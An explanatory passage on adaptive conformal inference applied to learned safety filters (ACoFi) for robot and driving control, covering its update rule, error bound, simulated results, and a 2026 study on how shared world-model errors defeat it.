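Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't need exchangeable cases. It adjusts the safety margin during operation, using recent errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies it to a hazard critic in a method called ACoFi. After each step, the software recalculates the safety of the last action from the state that followed. If the original estimate was too optimistic by more than the current margin, this counts as an error. The software then updates a working error rate:

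α_new = α_old + λ(α − error)

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and "error" is 1 if an error occurs and 0 otherwise. A lower working rate means a wider margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error.

After T steps, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

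(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ)

where α₁ is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of events. After 1,000 steps with the settings above, the difference is at most 0.017. For a target of 0.001, the possible difference after 1,000 steps is 0.021, which is 21 times the target, and it takes about 21,000 steps to bring it down to 0.001. The errors may also all come together, just before a crash.

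In a simulated driving task with 25 runs of 1,000 steps, a fixed threshold allowed an average of 140 unsafe steps per run, while ACoFi with α = 0.2 allowed 36. The policy reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter and 5.9 without one. A step counted as unsafe if the critic's own safety value was too low, so the unsafe-step counts don't show how many collisions the adaptive margin prevented.

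The guarantee has the same weakness, because the method checks the critic's estimate against a later estimate from the same critic and misses any error the two share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. ACoFi's measure of excess optimism stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so the margin didn't widen, and the car hit an obstacle.

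Cao and Bansal instead compare the next state a learned model predicted with the state the software infers from the new camera image. When the gap grows, their filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst predicted safety value among them. In the slippery zone, the gap rose sharply, and the car steered away in time. They also replayed recorded runs in which a real robot arm had thrown a tomato off a dustpan. When the camera images reached the model late, their method prevented twice as many of these failures as the best rival method.

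Cao and Bansal's method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, and they say it gives no formal safety guarantee. Part of it relies on ordinary conformal calibration to cap how wide the range of states can become. They note that filtering can break exchangeability here too if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.
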